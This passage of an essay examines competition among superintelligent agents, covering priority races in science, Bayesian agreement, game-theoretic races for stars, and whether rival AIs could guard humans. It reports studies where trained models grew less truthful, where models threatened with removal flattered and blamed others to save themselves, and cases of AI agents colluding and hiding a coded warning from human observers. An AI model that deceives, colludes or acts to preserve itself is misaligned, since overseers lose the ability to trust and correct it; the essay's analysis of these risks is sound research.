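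Most of the lost quality eventually came back because later teams solved the same proteins again, so the rivalry did correct its own errors, as Popper would have hoped. But it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down, since improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, at about $120,000 a time. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

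Losing a race does less damage than scientists fear. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had each deposited the same structure before a competitor's became public. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations, so the loser got about 44 of every 100 citations to the pair. Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

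The audience rewarded reputation as well as speed. A well-known laboratory that published before an obscure one got 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that published before a well-known one got only 46%.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%, and the resulting loss of citations at 59%, when it was 21%. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations by their estimates, and about 0.6% by the real figures. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). Superintelligent agents would presumably estimate these risks better and might rush less, but they would still have some reason to rush, because the loser does get less credit.

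Changing the rewards may help more. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, simulates a population of researchers whose habits evolve according to what is rewarded. Rewarding them for publishing first led them to use smaller samples, which made their findings less reliable. Larger rewards for coming second weakened this effect. Some journals have moved in this direction by letting scooped authors publish within a grace period.

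### Would superintelligent agents disagree?

If Hayek is right, a contest of ideas is worth holding only when the result is uncertain. Two superintelligent agents might be able to skip the contest by comparing what they know.

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents who meet three conditions cannot agree to disagree. Their probability estimates must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has. The first condition is that they start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before they have any evidence. The second is that they revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The third is that their current estimates are common knowledge, so that each agent knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

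A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a comet is on one of four equally likely tracks, and tracks 1 and 4 lead into the energy collectors. A's telescope can tell tracks 1 and 2 from tracks 3 and 4. B's can tell only whether the comet is on track 4. Each knows what the other's telescope can distinguish. The comet is actually on track 1, and the agents take turns announcing the probability of a collision:

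1. A announces 1/2. It would have said this whatever its telescope showed, so B learns nothing.
2. B has ruled out track 4 and announces 1/3. A learns that the comet is not on track 4.
3. A announces 1/2 again. If its telescope had shown tracks 3 and 4, it would now have said 0, so B learns that the comet is on track 1 or 2.
4. B announces 1/2, and they agree.

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that such conversations can be short. Two agents need to exchange only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson had expected that agreement might take absurdly long, which would have explained why honest people disagree.

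The reason is that the estimates become more informed each time an agent replies that it still disagrees. Their average square measures how informed they are. It can't exceed 1, and it rises by at least δε² whenever the next estimate has a probability of at least δ of differing from the last by more than ε. If ε and δ are both 0.1, each such step adds at least 0.001, so there can be no more than about 1,000 of them. This limit doesn't depend on how many facts the agents know.

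These conversations would be very different from human arguments. If B gives an event a 5% chance and A answers with 90%, A should expect B's next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas people rarely expect to change someone's mind that much.

The calculations needed to reach agreement are much harder than the conversation. Aaronson gave a method by which agents with limited computing power could imitate ideal Bayesians, but it is impractical because the time it takes grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) offers methods that need far less computation and assume nothing about how the evidence is distributed. What the agents announce also matters. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that state only which action they think best. Reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits, even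 in problems that require little communication.

Agents can also agree without being right. Suppose A sees one coin toss, B sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each says the probability is 1/2, so they agree at once, although either could have settled the question by saying how their coin landed. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the agreed estimate will be approximately correct.

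The weakest assumption is probably the common prior. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have defended it by arguing that, whatever made two people's priors differ, the two presumably had the same prior before that, so the difference is really one of experience. Aaronson disagrees, arguing that nothing in physics, biology or logic supplies a prior that every rational agent must accept, and that having different priors is part of what makes two agents different. His argument seems likely to hold for superintelligent agents that different developers built in different ways.

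Different priors matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose A starts out giving a theory a probability of 1/2 and B gives it 1/1,000. They then see a result that is 100 times more likely if the theory is true:

| | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any evidence** | 50% | 0.1% |
| **After one such result** | 99% | 9% |
| **After two** | 99.99% | 91% |
| **After three** | almost 100% | 99.9% |

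Lasting disputes about facts would therefore mostly concern questions that are hard to test, such as what happens in distant galaxies or how a new kind of society would turn out after a million years. The agents must also be honest to reach agreement, and an agent whose share of the star depends on what others believe has a reason to mislead them, as states do in Fearon's account of war. Even full agreement about facts would not settle what the star's energy should be used for.

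### When an audience decides

When neither evidence nor logic settles a dispute, or when the judges can't follow the argument, the side that persuades the judges wins, even if it is wrong. Mill called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. He claimed only that people tend to keep rediscovering a true opinion until it survives.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training language models to please an audience affects their accuracy. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented on them and chose one. In the most successful form of training, the model learned both to produce the preferred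 version and to predict the comments. It was instructed to stay truthful, but only popularity determined which version it learned from.

El and Zou then set each trained model against its untrained version and had another model, GPT-4o, check the messages for false or misleading claims:

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained version | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
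|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The campaign statements also used more populist language, and the social media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. The Llama posts were an exception, since they became both more popular and more accurate.

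The falsehoods explain only part of the models' success. In sales, training raised Llama's share of wins by 5.9 percentage points, while the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional flagged message had turned a certain loss into a win, most of the improvement must have come from something else, unless GPT-4o missed many false claims. The false claims look like a by-product that nothing in the training discouraged. Real people, not only simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

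Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported a similar result from a much larger study with people, published in *Science* in December 2025. In political conversations between 19 language models and almost 77,000 people in Britain, the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Persuasion can favour the truth when an opponent can answer back. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but could see which of the models' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, probably because the side with the right answer had better evidence to quote. In El and Zou's study, the models had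 no opponent to expose false claims, and the audience had no text to check them against.

### When the loser is removed

Losing had no consequences in the debates that Khan and colleagues arranged. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary debates between language models with debates in which the models were warned that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed each task over several rounds. Only one of the three sets of tasks had answers that could be checked; the other two were research proposals and persuasive essays.

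A language model scored the debaters for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. Higher scores mean more of this behaviour:

| Task | Ordinary debate | Loser removed | Loser removed, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions with a correct answer** | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| **Research proposals** | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| **Persuasive essays** | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

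The threat of removal made this behaviour more common everywhere, but the scores rose to about six times as high on the open tasks as on the questions with a correct answer. Checking may not explain all of this difference, since an essay meant to persuade invites strong language anyway. The work also got worse, with accuracy on the questions falling from 24% to 20% and the factual score of the essays from 0.50 to 0.26.

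The fair judge was another language model, which commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and originality after every round. It roughly halved the bad behaviour on the research proposals and made the essays more factual. But accuracy on the questions fell further, to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the debaters converge too early and discouraged the guessing that a difficult search requires.

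A judge that favoured certain debaters regardless of what they wrote produced more flattery. Letting the debaters vote on which proposal was worst reduced the bad behaviour about as well as a fair judge did. But as debaters were eliminated, the models increasingly used their votes to blame others and save themselves. No model had anything real to lose, so these results show how the models respond to a description of danger, and agents that were really at risk might behave differently.

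### Who could keep the contest fair

A contest of ideas is least likely to do harm when the rivals accept the same test, no side controls the judge, and the losers remain secure. Each of these conditions is easier to meet in some disputes than in others.

When A and B disagree about a collector's coating, they can build both versions and measure the output. There is no comparable test for how to govern a galaxy, because nobody can try one constitution, return the galaxy to its starting state and try another. The agents could run smaller trials first, but they would have to agree beforehand on what counted as success, and their values might differ on that.

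Any agent able to follow an argument between superintelligent rivals well enough to judge it is likely to be a potential rival too, so an independent judge would be hard to find. Two rivals could instead build a judge together and inspect it, as they might build a machine to compare their weapons. A singleton could provide courts for everyone beneath it, but no one could trust those courts in a dispute about the singleton's own rule, the subject on which Mill would most have wanted open argument.

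Protecting losers reduces what the winner can gain. If the accepted theory gets all 100 units of the star's energy, two rivals in Tullock's contest will spend 50 units between them on persuading the audience. If each is guaranteed 40 units and only the remaining 20 depend on the argument, they will spend 10. The guarantee also weakens the reward for good work. Hill and Stein point out that large rewards for being first can encourage intense effort on important problems and early publication. A fixed guarantee is therefore more useful where rivals would otherwise have put most of their effort into rhetoric than where they would have made discoveries.

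Human scientists get these protections largely from outsiders. Universities pay people whose theories have failed, journals choose referees, and the police protect the homes of both sides. Superintelligent agents in a multipolar world would have no such outsiders. The writer David Brin has proposed rule-bound contests in which AI systems hold one another to account, though someone would still have to enforce the rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says people need to prepare for the risk that AI will distort how societies reason. It recommends building AI tools for collective decision-making early, so that they are in wide use before progress accelerates.

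The agents might also provide the protections themselves. If A and B expect thousands of disputes and each expects to lose about half of them, both gain from a rule that protects losers. The rule is much harder to keep when one dispute outweighs all the others. For instance, if the winner could use its theory to build a weapon the loser could not match, the loser would keep its 40 units only as long as the winner chose to honour the guarantee.

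## Does lasting competition wear away what the competitors value?

Suppose A and B honour every guarantee and never fight, but keep competing for energy for thousands of years. Each could still lose what it values. A might keep up with B and survive, but only by spending less and less of its energy on the enormous computation it wanted the energy for. People fear losing art, play, affection and even consciousness in this way, because all of these may use resources that an agent could put into growth.

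### Giving up art to keep up

Bostrom described two versions of this loss in his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution". Both involve uploads, software copies of human minds that can edit and copy themselves. In the first, uploads replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same work better, until the economy is more complex than ever but nothing in it has experiences. In the second, agents still have experiences but give up jokes, games, art and romance. Bostrom suggested that people enjoy many of these partly because they once served to show off their abilities. Agents that could prove their abilities with a direct test would not need such displays, and those that kept them up would fall behind.

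A small difference in spending is enough to make one competitor fall behind another. Suppose A and B each start with 100 units of resources, which grow by 10% a year. B reinvests everything, but A spends 1% of what it has on art at the end of each year. After 50 years B has 11,739 units and A has 7,102.

By then, though, A can buy 71 times as much art as it could at the start. Its shrinking share becomes a loss only when there is no room left to grow, as with the slower-growing lineage earlier.

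The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this worry famous with his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander took Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used the name for any system in which competitors sacrifice something they value and end up no further ahead. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, so none earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his off earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and have the same reason to switch theirs off.

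In another example, rats arrive on an island with so much food that they have time for art. They multiply until food is scarce. Rats that give up art to spend more time looking for food then have more offspring, and eventually no artists are left.

Carlsmith thinks the essay does not separate two problems clearly enough. The first is a negative-sum race, which an agreement can end. Every fish farmer would sign a contract that forced all of them to run filters, because each would earn $700 instead of nothing. The second is a competition in which holding a value is itself a handicap. A rat that loves art can't make such an agreement with rivals that want only to have more young, because it would be asking them to give up the one thing they want.

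### The race for empty stars

Hanson's model of colonists racing from star to star is the best-known example of a race that could use up most of its own prize. Each colony grows at its star for a while and then launches seeds towards other stars. The average number of new colonies that an old one founds is

G = R / (C × M)

where R is what the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is what each seed uses up, and M is the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive.

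Suppose the stars are ten light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one in a thousand arrives. A new colony has enough resources for one seed, and its resources double every year. The results depend on how long it stays:

| Years at each star | Seeds launched | New colonies, on average | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | 512 | 0.5 | 34.5% |
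| **10** | 1,024 | 1 | 33.3% |
| **20** | about 1 million | about 1,000 | 25% |

Colonists that leave after nine years travel fastest but die out. Those that wait 20 years multiply a thousandfold at each stop, but soon find others have reached the next stars first. The colonists that stay at the frontier are those that wait just long enough to replace themselves. Hanson argues more generally that a frontier where colonists more than replace themselves (G above 1) can't last, because some of them could give up a little growth for a little more speed, and their descendants would become the new frontier.

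A colony that spent half its resources on art just before launching would need another year to make up the loss. If its descendants did the same at every stop, they would reach a star 300 light-years away 30 years too late.

Much of the effort would go into making seeds tougher. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger per light-year raises that to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore gain from the first improvement even if each seed took several hundred thousand times as many resources to build.

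In the model, colonists that fall behind the frontier hurry to catch up instead of starting slow projects. Large regions could therefore end up nearly empty, with plenty of resources left unused, so the model does not imply that colonists burn everything they pass. Anyone who had hoped to fill those regions with happy lives would lose that future through neglect.

The racers themselves might regret a race like this. Suppose A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for an empty one of the same size. As in Tullock's contest, each gets a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of what the two burn to reach it. In equilibrium, each burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns, and ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy, each would have ended up with a whole galaxy.

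Such an agreement may have to come early. Values that don't help colonists stay in front can become a handicap at Hanson's frontier, so after long selection the colonists there want whatever keeps them in front. The founders might have regretted the waste of the race and gladly signed a treaty, but their distant descendants would see nothing to gain from one.

It is uncertain how much energy a race across space would use up. Reaching 99.9% of light speed instead of 99% takes 3.5 times as much energy and shortens the trip by less than 1%. Such small gains near the speed of light might limit how much energy racers use on speed, but they could also use it to launch more ships or to protect them.

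*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the length of each hop also matters. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act over. Long flights directly to distant galaxies would involve few generations and limited resources. The paper adds that the existing model of such flights is not optimised for speed, so competition might lead to different strategies.

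### Waiting until the race is over

An agent that loves art can avoid falling behind by waiting to make it. Suppose A spends nothing on art for 50 years and reinvests everything, as B does. Both then have 11,739 units, which A can start spending on art and B on probes. Their final goals don't affect this result as long as both reinvest everything until the same date. By waiting instead of spending 1% a year on art, A gives up about 865 units of art over the 50 years but ends with 4,637 more units.

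The general idea is called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI. He supposed that whatever an AI with bad goals might do to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they could later use for any purpose. He offered this as an assumption to use in arguments and did not claim to have proved it.

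In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument about Hanson's race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another that only wants to spread as fast as possible. The first can spread at nearly full speed and create the happy lives afterwards. Its probes need only one additional instruction, perhaps a billionth of the data they already carry. Shulman guessed that this might slow them by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years they would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind their rivals, far less than the differences caused by dust, exploding stars and uneven gaps between stars.

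Cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can travel, so the race to claim stars ends before a tiny difference in speed can matter. In an endless universe full of unclaimed stars, the same difference would eventually decide the outcome.

Shulman also expected the pressure to waste resources to fall as the universe filled up. Burning a galaxy makes sense only if it helps an agent win others, and there are none left to win beyond the last ones within reach.

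A reader objected that this plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience. This is convincing if the probe's goals can stay fixed for billions of years, which depends on the checks against copying errors and drift discussed earlier. It is less convincing for a society that has to go without everything it loves for that long, because someone would still have to want to make art or music after a billion years in which nobody did.

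### One per cent faster

Shulman's probes lose only a trillionth of their speed because they can otherwise do everything their rivals do. Carlsmith worries about rivals that do something the patient side would hate to copy. For example, a power-maximising agent, which wants growth and resources for their own sake, might burn each galaxy it reaches to travel 1% faster to the next.

If A and B expand in separate directions, being 1% faster gains B very little. The volume each can reach grows with the cube of its speed, and 1.01³ is about 1.03, so B gets about 3% more volume than A. But B burns all of it, while A keeps its galaxies intact.

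If both want the same stars and the first to arrive keeps them, B gets nearly everything. If they start ten light-years apart and B's ships can fly past A's stars without interference, A will be first only at stars within a ball about 500 light-years in radius. B will be first everywhere else, across billions of light-years.

A 1% advantage matters a great deal between neighbours but hardly at all between civilisations that start far apart. If A and B had started a billion light-years apart, the same calculation would give A a ball with a radius of 50 billion light-years, which is more than either can reach. Their border would lie only slightly closer to A than to B.

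If A does need to match B's speed, it may have to burn galaxies as B does, but it can stop before the end. Suppose each hop covers a tenth of the greatest distance that anyone can travel. Burning the galaxies in the outermost tenth can't take anyone further, and because a sphere has most of its volume near its surface, those galaxies make up 27% of the total. A can keep its share of them. If each hop covers only a hundredth of the distance, the last hop contains just 3%. Long hops therefore protect what A values by giving selection fewer generations and by leaving more galaxies that nobody needs as fuel.

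### Handicaps that waiting does not remove

The effect of a handicap depends on whether the handicap occurs once or repeatedly. If A starts with 90 units and B with 100, and both grow at the same rate, A will always have 47% of the total. If A also loses 1% of its units every year, its share will keep shrinking towards zero.

Christiano used this distinction to answer the objection that people who care less about the distant future than an AI does will put less into influencing it. He thought this gives the AI only a one-time advantage. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. If A started with 10 units instead of 90, it would have only 9% of the total for ever.

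Waiting until the race is over before turning to art fails if B is a power-maximiser that never considers the race over. When A turns to art, B may use its resources to attack A. If an attacker needs ten units to overcome one unit of defence, A can hold off a B of equal size with a tenth of its resources and use the rest as it likes. If attack and defence are equally efficient, any resources A puts into art leave it exposed. B also has no reason to accept a treaty limiting arms, because it values having weapons as much as anything else it could own.

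One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and therefore estimated that letting power-maximising agents compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. He argued that whoever reaches a star first can defend it with few resources against attackers from far away. But he also noted that the most efficient structures around a star may be too large to dodge attacks, which would weaken this argument. Carlsmith treats the question as open.

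**Moral limits on means.** A may refuse to lie, steal or use workers that suffer, even when doing so would help it grow. It may also be unable to copy B's recklessness. In an example adapted from Wei Dai, A and B both want to control the same star system. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, because B would preserve some of what A cares about. B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. If the system is destroyed, both get 0.

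A moves first. It can surrender, wait, or launch an attack that has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of destroying everything. If A waits, B has the same choices. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning. B would attack, because this is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, and waiting is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this:

| A's choice | What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | B attacks | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
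| **Attack** | A wins or everything is destroyed | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| **Surrender** | B wins | 2 |

A surrenders, so B wins without taking any risk. Both agents understand the situation perfectly, and A could launch the same attack. A loses because it alone finds something worth saving in the other's victory.

**Vulnerable dependants.** If A looks after humans, feeding them should become easier as A grows. An agent with a whole star could spare the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is a tiny part of the Sun's output. Protecting humans is harder, because A can hide copies of itself in many places but can't copy or hide biological bodies as easily. A rival could threaten the humans to force concessions from A. Surviving a war might require A to move them into sealed bunkers and control what information reaches them, which would sacrifice part of the life it was trying to protect.

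**Time for reflection.** Suppose A spends 100 years working out what it really wants before it launches any ships. If A has its own part of the universe, it will lose almost nothing by waiting, since the journeys ahead take billions of years. But if B starts ten light-years away and launches at once at half the speed of light, its ships will arrive at A's home star in 20 years, long before A has finished thinking. B will end up owning the universe, even if it later regrets what it did with it.

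Humans who rely on AI systems may also fall behind by making mistakes. Wei Dai argued that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans for itself, especially if rivals exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that the user could ask the AI to gather flexible influence and make sure the user stays in control of it, rather than give a narrow order such as starting a car company. But he agreed that people might give their resources to an AI with bad goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

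These examples do not show that good values usually lose. When a listener asked about this, Carlsmith conceded that he was free to choose the rival in each case. A rival could have moral rules or dependants of its own, and real competition may never produce the exact opponent a thought experiment needs. His case is strongest for power-maximising agents, because an agent that starts to value resources for their own sake has one less reason to stop gathering them. If he is right, no treaty will solve the problem, and the only option left is an authority that limits this kind of growth.

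### Values that competition created

A universe of power-maximising agents might not be as empty as Bostrom feared. Carlsmith points out that such agents would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any mind that understands itself well enough is conscious, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing useful abilities. Carlsmith is less hopeful that pleasure and beauty would survive.

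Millidge goes further and argues that competition created most of the values people are afraid of losing. Human ancestors competed intensely for food and mates, and still became capable of friendship and fairness. He thinks this happened because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals that don't. Affection holds such groups together, while anger and envy lead their members to punish cheats and resist anyone who gains too much power. Curiosity and play help animals discover things they could not learn by repeating what already works. Cultures then turned these drives into ideals such as justice and honour, which they could teach to children.

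Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about slack, the spare resources that let an agent do something other than compete. Alexander thought values survive because of slack. Millidge thinks that without competition, traits mostly drift at random, and that most random changes are for the worse.

Millidge does not expect competition to produce such values everywhere. He gives six conditions, several of which might change among superintelligent agents:

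| Condition | Why it matters | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| **Roughly equal power** | A coalition can restrain any member | One agent may become stronger than all the others together |
| **Gains from cooperation** | Helping others can pay | Agents with a single goal each may have little to trade |
| **A need to prevent cheating** | Honesty and fairness help to keep cheats in check | Agents that read each other's minds may make cheating impossible |
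| **Memory and reputation** | Past behaviour affects how others respond | Longer lives and better memories could strengthen this |
| **Good communication** | Large groups can make plans and settle disputes | Agents could share thoughts directly, or even merge |
| **Limited computing power** | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | Agents may calculate the best action in every case |

Some of these changes would make cooperation easier but the values less necessary. If A and B can read each other's minds, neither needs an honest character. If they can calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, neither needs a rule against it. They might never betray each other, but only because the calculation always favoured cooperation.

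Several readers of Millidge's talk thought he had explained cooperative behaviour but not why anyone would care about others for their own sake. One argued that people readily drop habits that are no longer useful, as children stop asking their parents for lifts when they learn to drive. An agent that was friendly only because it was useful would likewise stop being friendly when it was no longer useful. Another reader compared such agents with corporations, which can have reputations and keep agreements although nobody values them for their own sake. Millidge's evidence is stronger against the claim that competition always destroys care for others, because human evolution is a counterexample. It gives weaker support to the claim that competition would create such care again in very different minds.

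The most serious objection is that kindness arose mainly among humans of similar power. Suppose A earns 1 unit a year by trading with B, and could instead seize B's 100 units. If B can destroy 120 of A's units while resisting, A does better to trade. If B is weaker and can destroy only 5, A gains 95 units by seizing everything, as much as it would from 95 years of trade.

One reader pointed out that humans have often treated other animals this way. Someone defending the talk conceded in reply that competition does not reliably produce goodness, and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans. Some people protect animals that could never repay or punish them, so kindness can extend beyond the relationships that produced it. But such kindness depends on the stronger side already caring, and on its being able to care without falling behind rivals that don't.

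## Can competition be harmless to the competitors and still harm others?

Humans might be safe among superintelligent agents even if none of the agents cared about them. An agent that robbed humans would grow stronger, so its rivals would have a reason to stop it. Two rivals could then protect humans by watching each other. This works only if each rival gains more by exposing the other than by joining it in robbing humans and splitting the gains.

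### Rivals as guards

David Brin described such an arrangement in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He thinks people usually imagine advanced AI in one of three forms: programs run by a few powerful institutions, copies that spread everywhere, or a single system that rules everything. These remind him of feudalism, chaos and despotism. He would prefer AI systems to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength that compete under rules, as people do in courts, markets and science. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2024) compares them to lawyers, because people already protect themselves by setting lawyers against each other.

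Under Brin's proposal, each AI system above a certain level of ability would keep a "soul kernel", a kind of identity card, in one piece of hardware. The system could do most of its work elsewhere, but anyone could query the kernel to check whom they were dealing with. People, companies and other AI systems would refuse to do business with a system that failed the check. A system that exposed another's misconduct would earn memory, processing power or physical resources. Brin expects regulators to be too slow to catch superintelligent cheats, but thinks that other AI systems might keep up however capable the cheats became.

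A reward for reporting cheating may fail if the cheater can offer a larger bribe. Suppose A cheats humans out of 30 units of energy, B notices, and humans give 5 units for a report. A can offer B 10 units to keep quiet, and both gain. If six independent rivals notice, A must give each of them more than 5 units, because any one of them could report it, so the bribes would total more than the 30 units A took.

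This protection weakens as the prize grows. With 300 units at stake, A could pay the six rivals 10 units each and keep 240. To prevent this, humans would have to offer at least 50 units for a report, and the rivals would have to believe that humans could pay. The rivals must also be independent, since six copies with a shared goal would act as one witness. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin therefore asks for a variety of designs and minds under fair competition. He says in the WIRED essay that he doesn't know whether his plan will work.

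Foresight Institute relies on the same kind of rivalry. If every agent is small compared with all the others together, each has an interest in keeping the rules that let it benefit from the others' work. An agent's goals then matter much less, because even an agent that wants unlimited resources can get them only by offering something in return. This requires security that holds up against very intelligent attackers, and machines that monitor one another in the physical world, since otherwise an agent could take what it wanted instead of trading for it.

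### Rivals as allies

Rivals can also preserve the balance between them by harming someone else. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each worried that the others would gain too much territory. They dealt with this partly by dividing Poland among themselves, and by 1795 no Polish state remained. Similarly, B would object if A seized 10 units of energy from humans, but might not if A and B each took 5.

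Being able to read each other's code could prevent a war between A and B, but it would also make such a pact easier to keep, because each could verify that the other would not betray it to humans. Foresight Institute warns that AI agents might cooperate better than humans because they can make binding commitments. It also describes an experiment in which an AI was not supposed to reveal inside information about Microsoft but was allowed to talk about the weather. The AI mentioned clouds on the horizon, which another AI understood as a warning but which meant nothing to human observers. Pricing programs that learn to collude without exchanging messages would be even harder to catch.

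In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had communicated and acted together even though their developer had meant to isolate them from one another. Setting up several separate agents therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be rivals. Brin's plan works only if the agents have different goals and the reward for reporting is worth more to them than their share of a joint theft.

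### Why the strong trade with the weak

Agents that respect property might still trade with humans out of self-interest. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The gains come from comparative advantage, which depends on how much of one good each party gives up to produce another.

Suppose A and a human can each spend an hour cleaning energy collectors or making designs:

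| | Collectors cleaned in an hour | Designs made in an hour | Designs given up for each collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| **Human** | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A is 100 times better than the human at cleaning and 1,000 times better at design. Both gain if they agree to trade half a design for each collector cleaned. In an hour, the human can clean ten collectors and receive five designs, instead of making one alone. A gives up five designs, instead of the ten it could have made in the time it would take to clean the collectors itself.

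Foresight Institute uses comparative advantage to argue that superintelligent agents might keep cooperating with humans, but this depends on how much the agents gain. In this example, A saves the 18 seconds it would take to make five designs. Finding a human, explaining the job and checking the result could easily take longer.

### Work that no longer pays for food

Even if the trade goes ahead, it may not pay a human enough to live on. Comparative advantage means that a human can do better by trading than by working alone with the same resources, but it does not guarantee that the human can afford those resources.

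Suppose a field of 1,000 square metres grows enough grain to feed one person. Solar panels covering half of the same field could produce about 480 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day in a sunny place. If a machine can do a person's daily work with 10 kilowatt-hours, nobody will pay the person much more than the price of that electricity. Leaving aside the price of the panels and the machine, a day's rent on the field could therefore rise to about 48 days' wages. The person would still be better off working than not working, but could not rent enough land to grow food.

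Something like this happened to horses. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. They could still pull ploughs just as well, but tractors made their work worth less than their feed. Horses could not own the fields that fed them, whereas a human who owned a field could keep growing grain there, whatever rent others offered, as long as the law still protected the owner.

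A reader of the Foresight Institute chapter compared the position of humans to that of orangutans. Voluntary exchange has made many humans rich, but it has done nothing for orangutans, who can't take part in it. People don't hire orangutans for the skills that humans lack, and they have cleared much of the orangutans' forest. The reader added that even a voluntary trade can leave humans worse off, because people make predictable mistakes that a superintelligent agent could exploit.

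Foresight Institute sees an important difference between humans and orangutans, because humans can set the rules for dealing with AI systems before the systems become more powerful than they are. This is an advantage, but humans keep it only if the agents go on obeying those rules when they no longer have to.

Human power does not harm every weaker species. Beekeepers look after bees, and people mostly leave jellyfish alone. But these examples are reassuring only about superintelligent agents that need little from the places where humans live.

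### Whose work and whose values

Carlsmith agrees that human labour will not be competitive in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't need to be good at guarding. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Similarly, AI systems could do all the work while humans decided what it was for.

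Humans could survive without jobs if they owned enough land, energy and machines, or if agents that cared about them did. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and thinks it could fail in many ways. For instance, agents may not really share their owners' values, or an owner may be unable to judge what an agent is doing. Even if both problems were solved, humans could slowly lose influence by spending too much of what they earned.

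Suppose humans own 90% of all wealth, AI-run enterprises own the other 10%, and both earn a 10% return each year. Humans spend half their earnings, and the enterprises reinvest everything. After 100 years humans are about 131 times richer, but they own only 8% of the total. If the supply of land has not grown, the enterprises can outbid them for almost all of it.

### Losing influence without an attack

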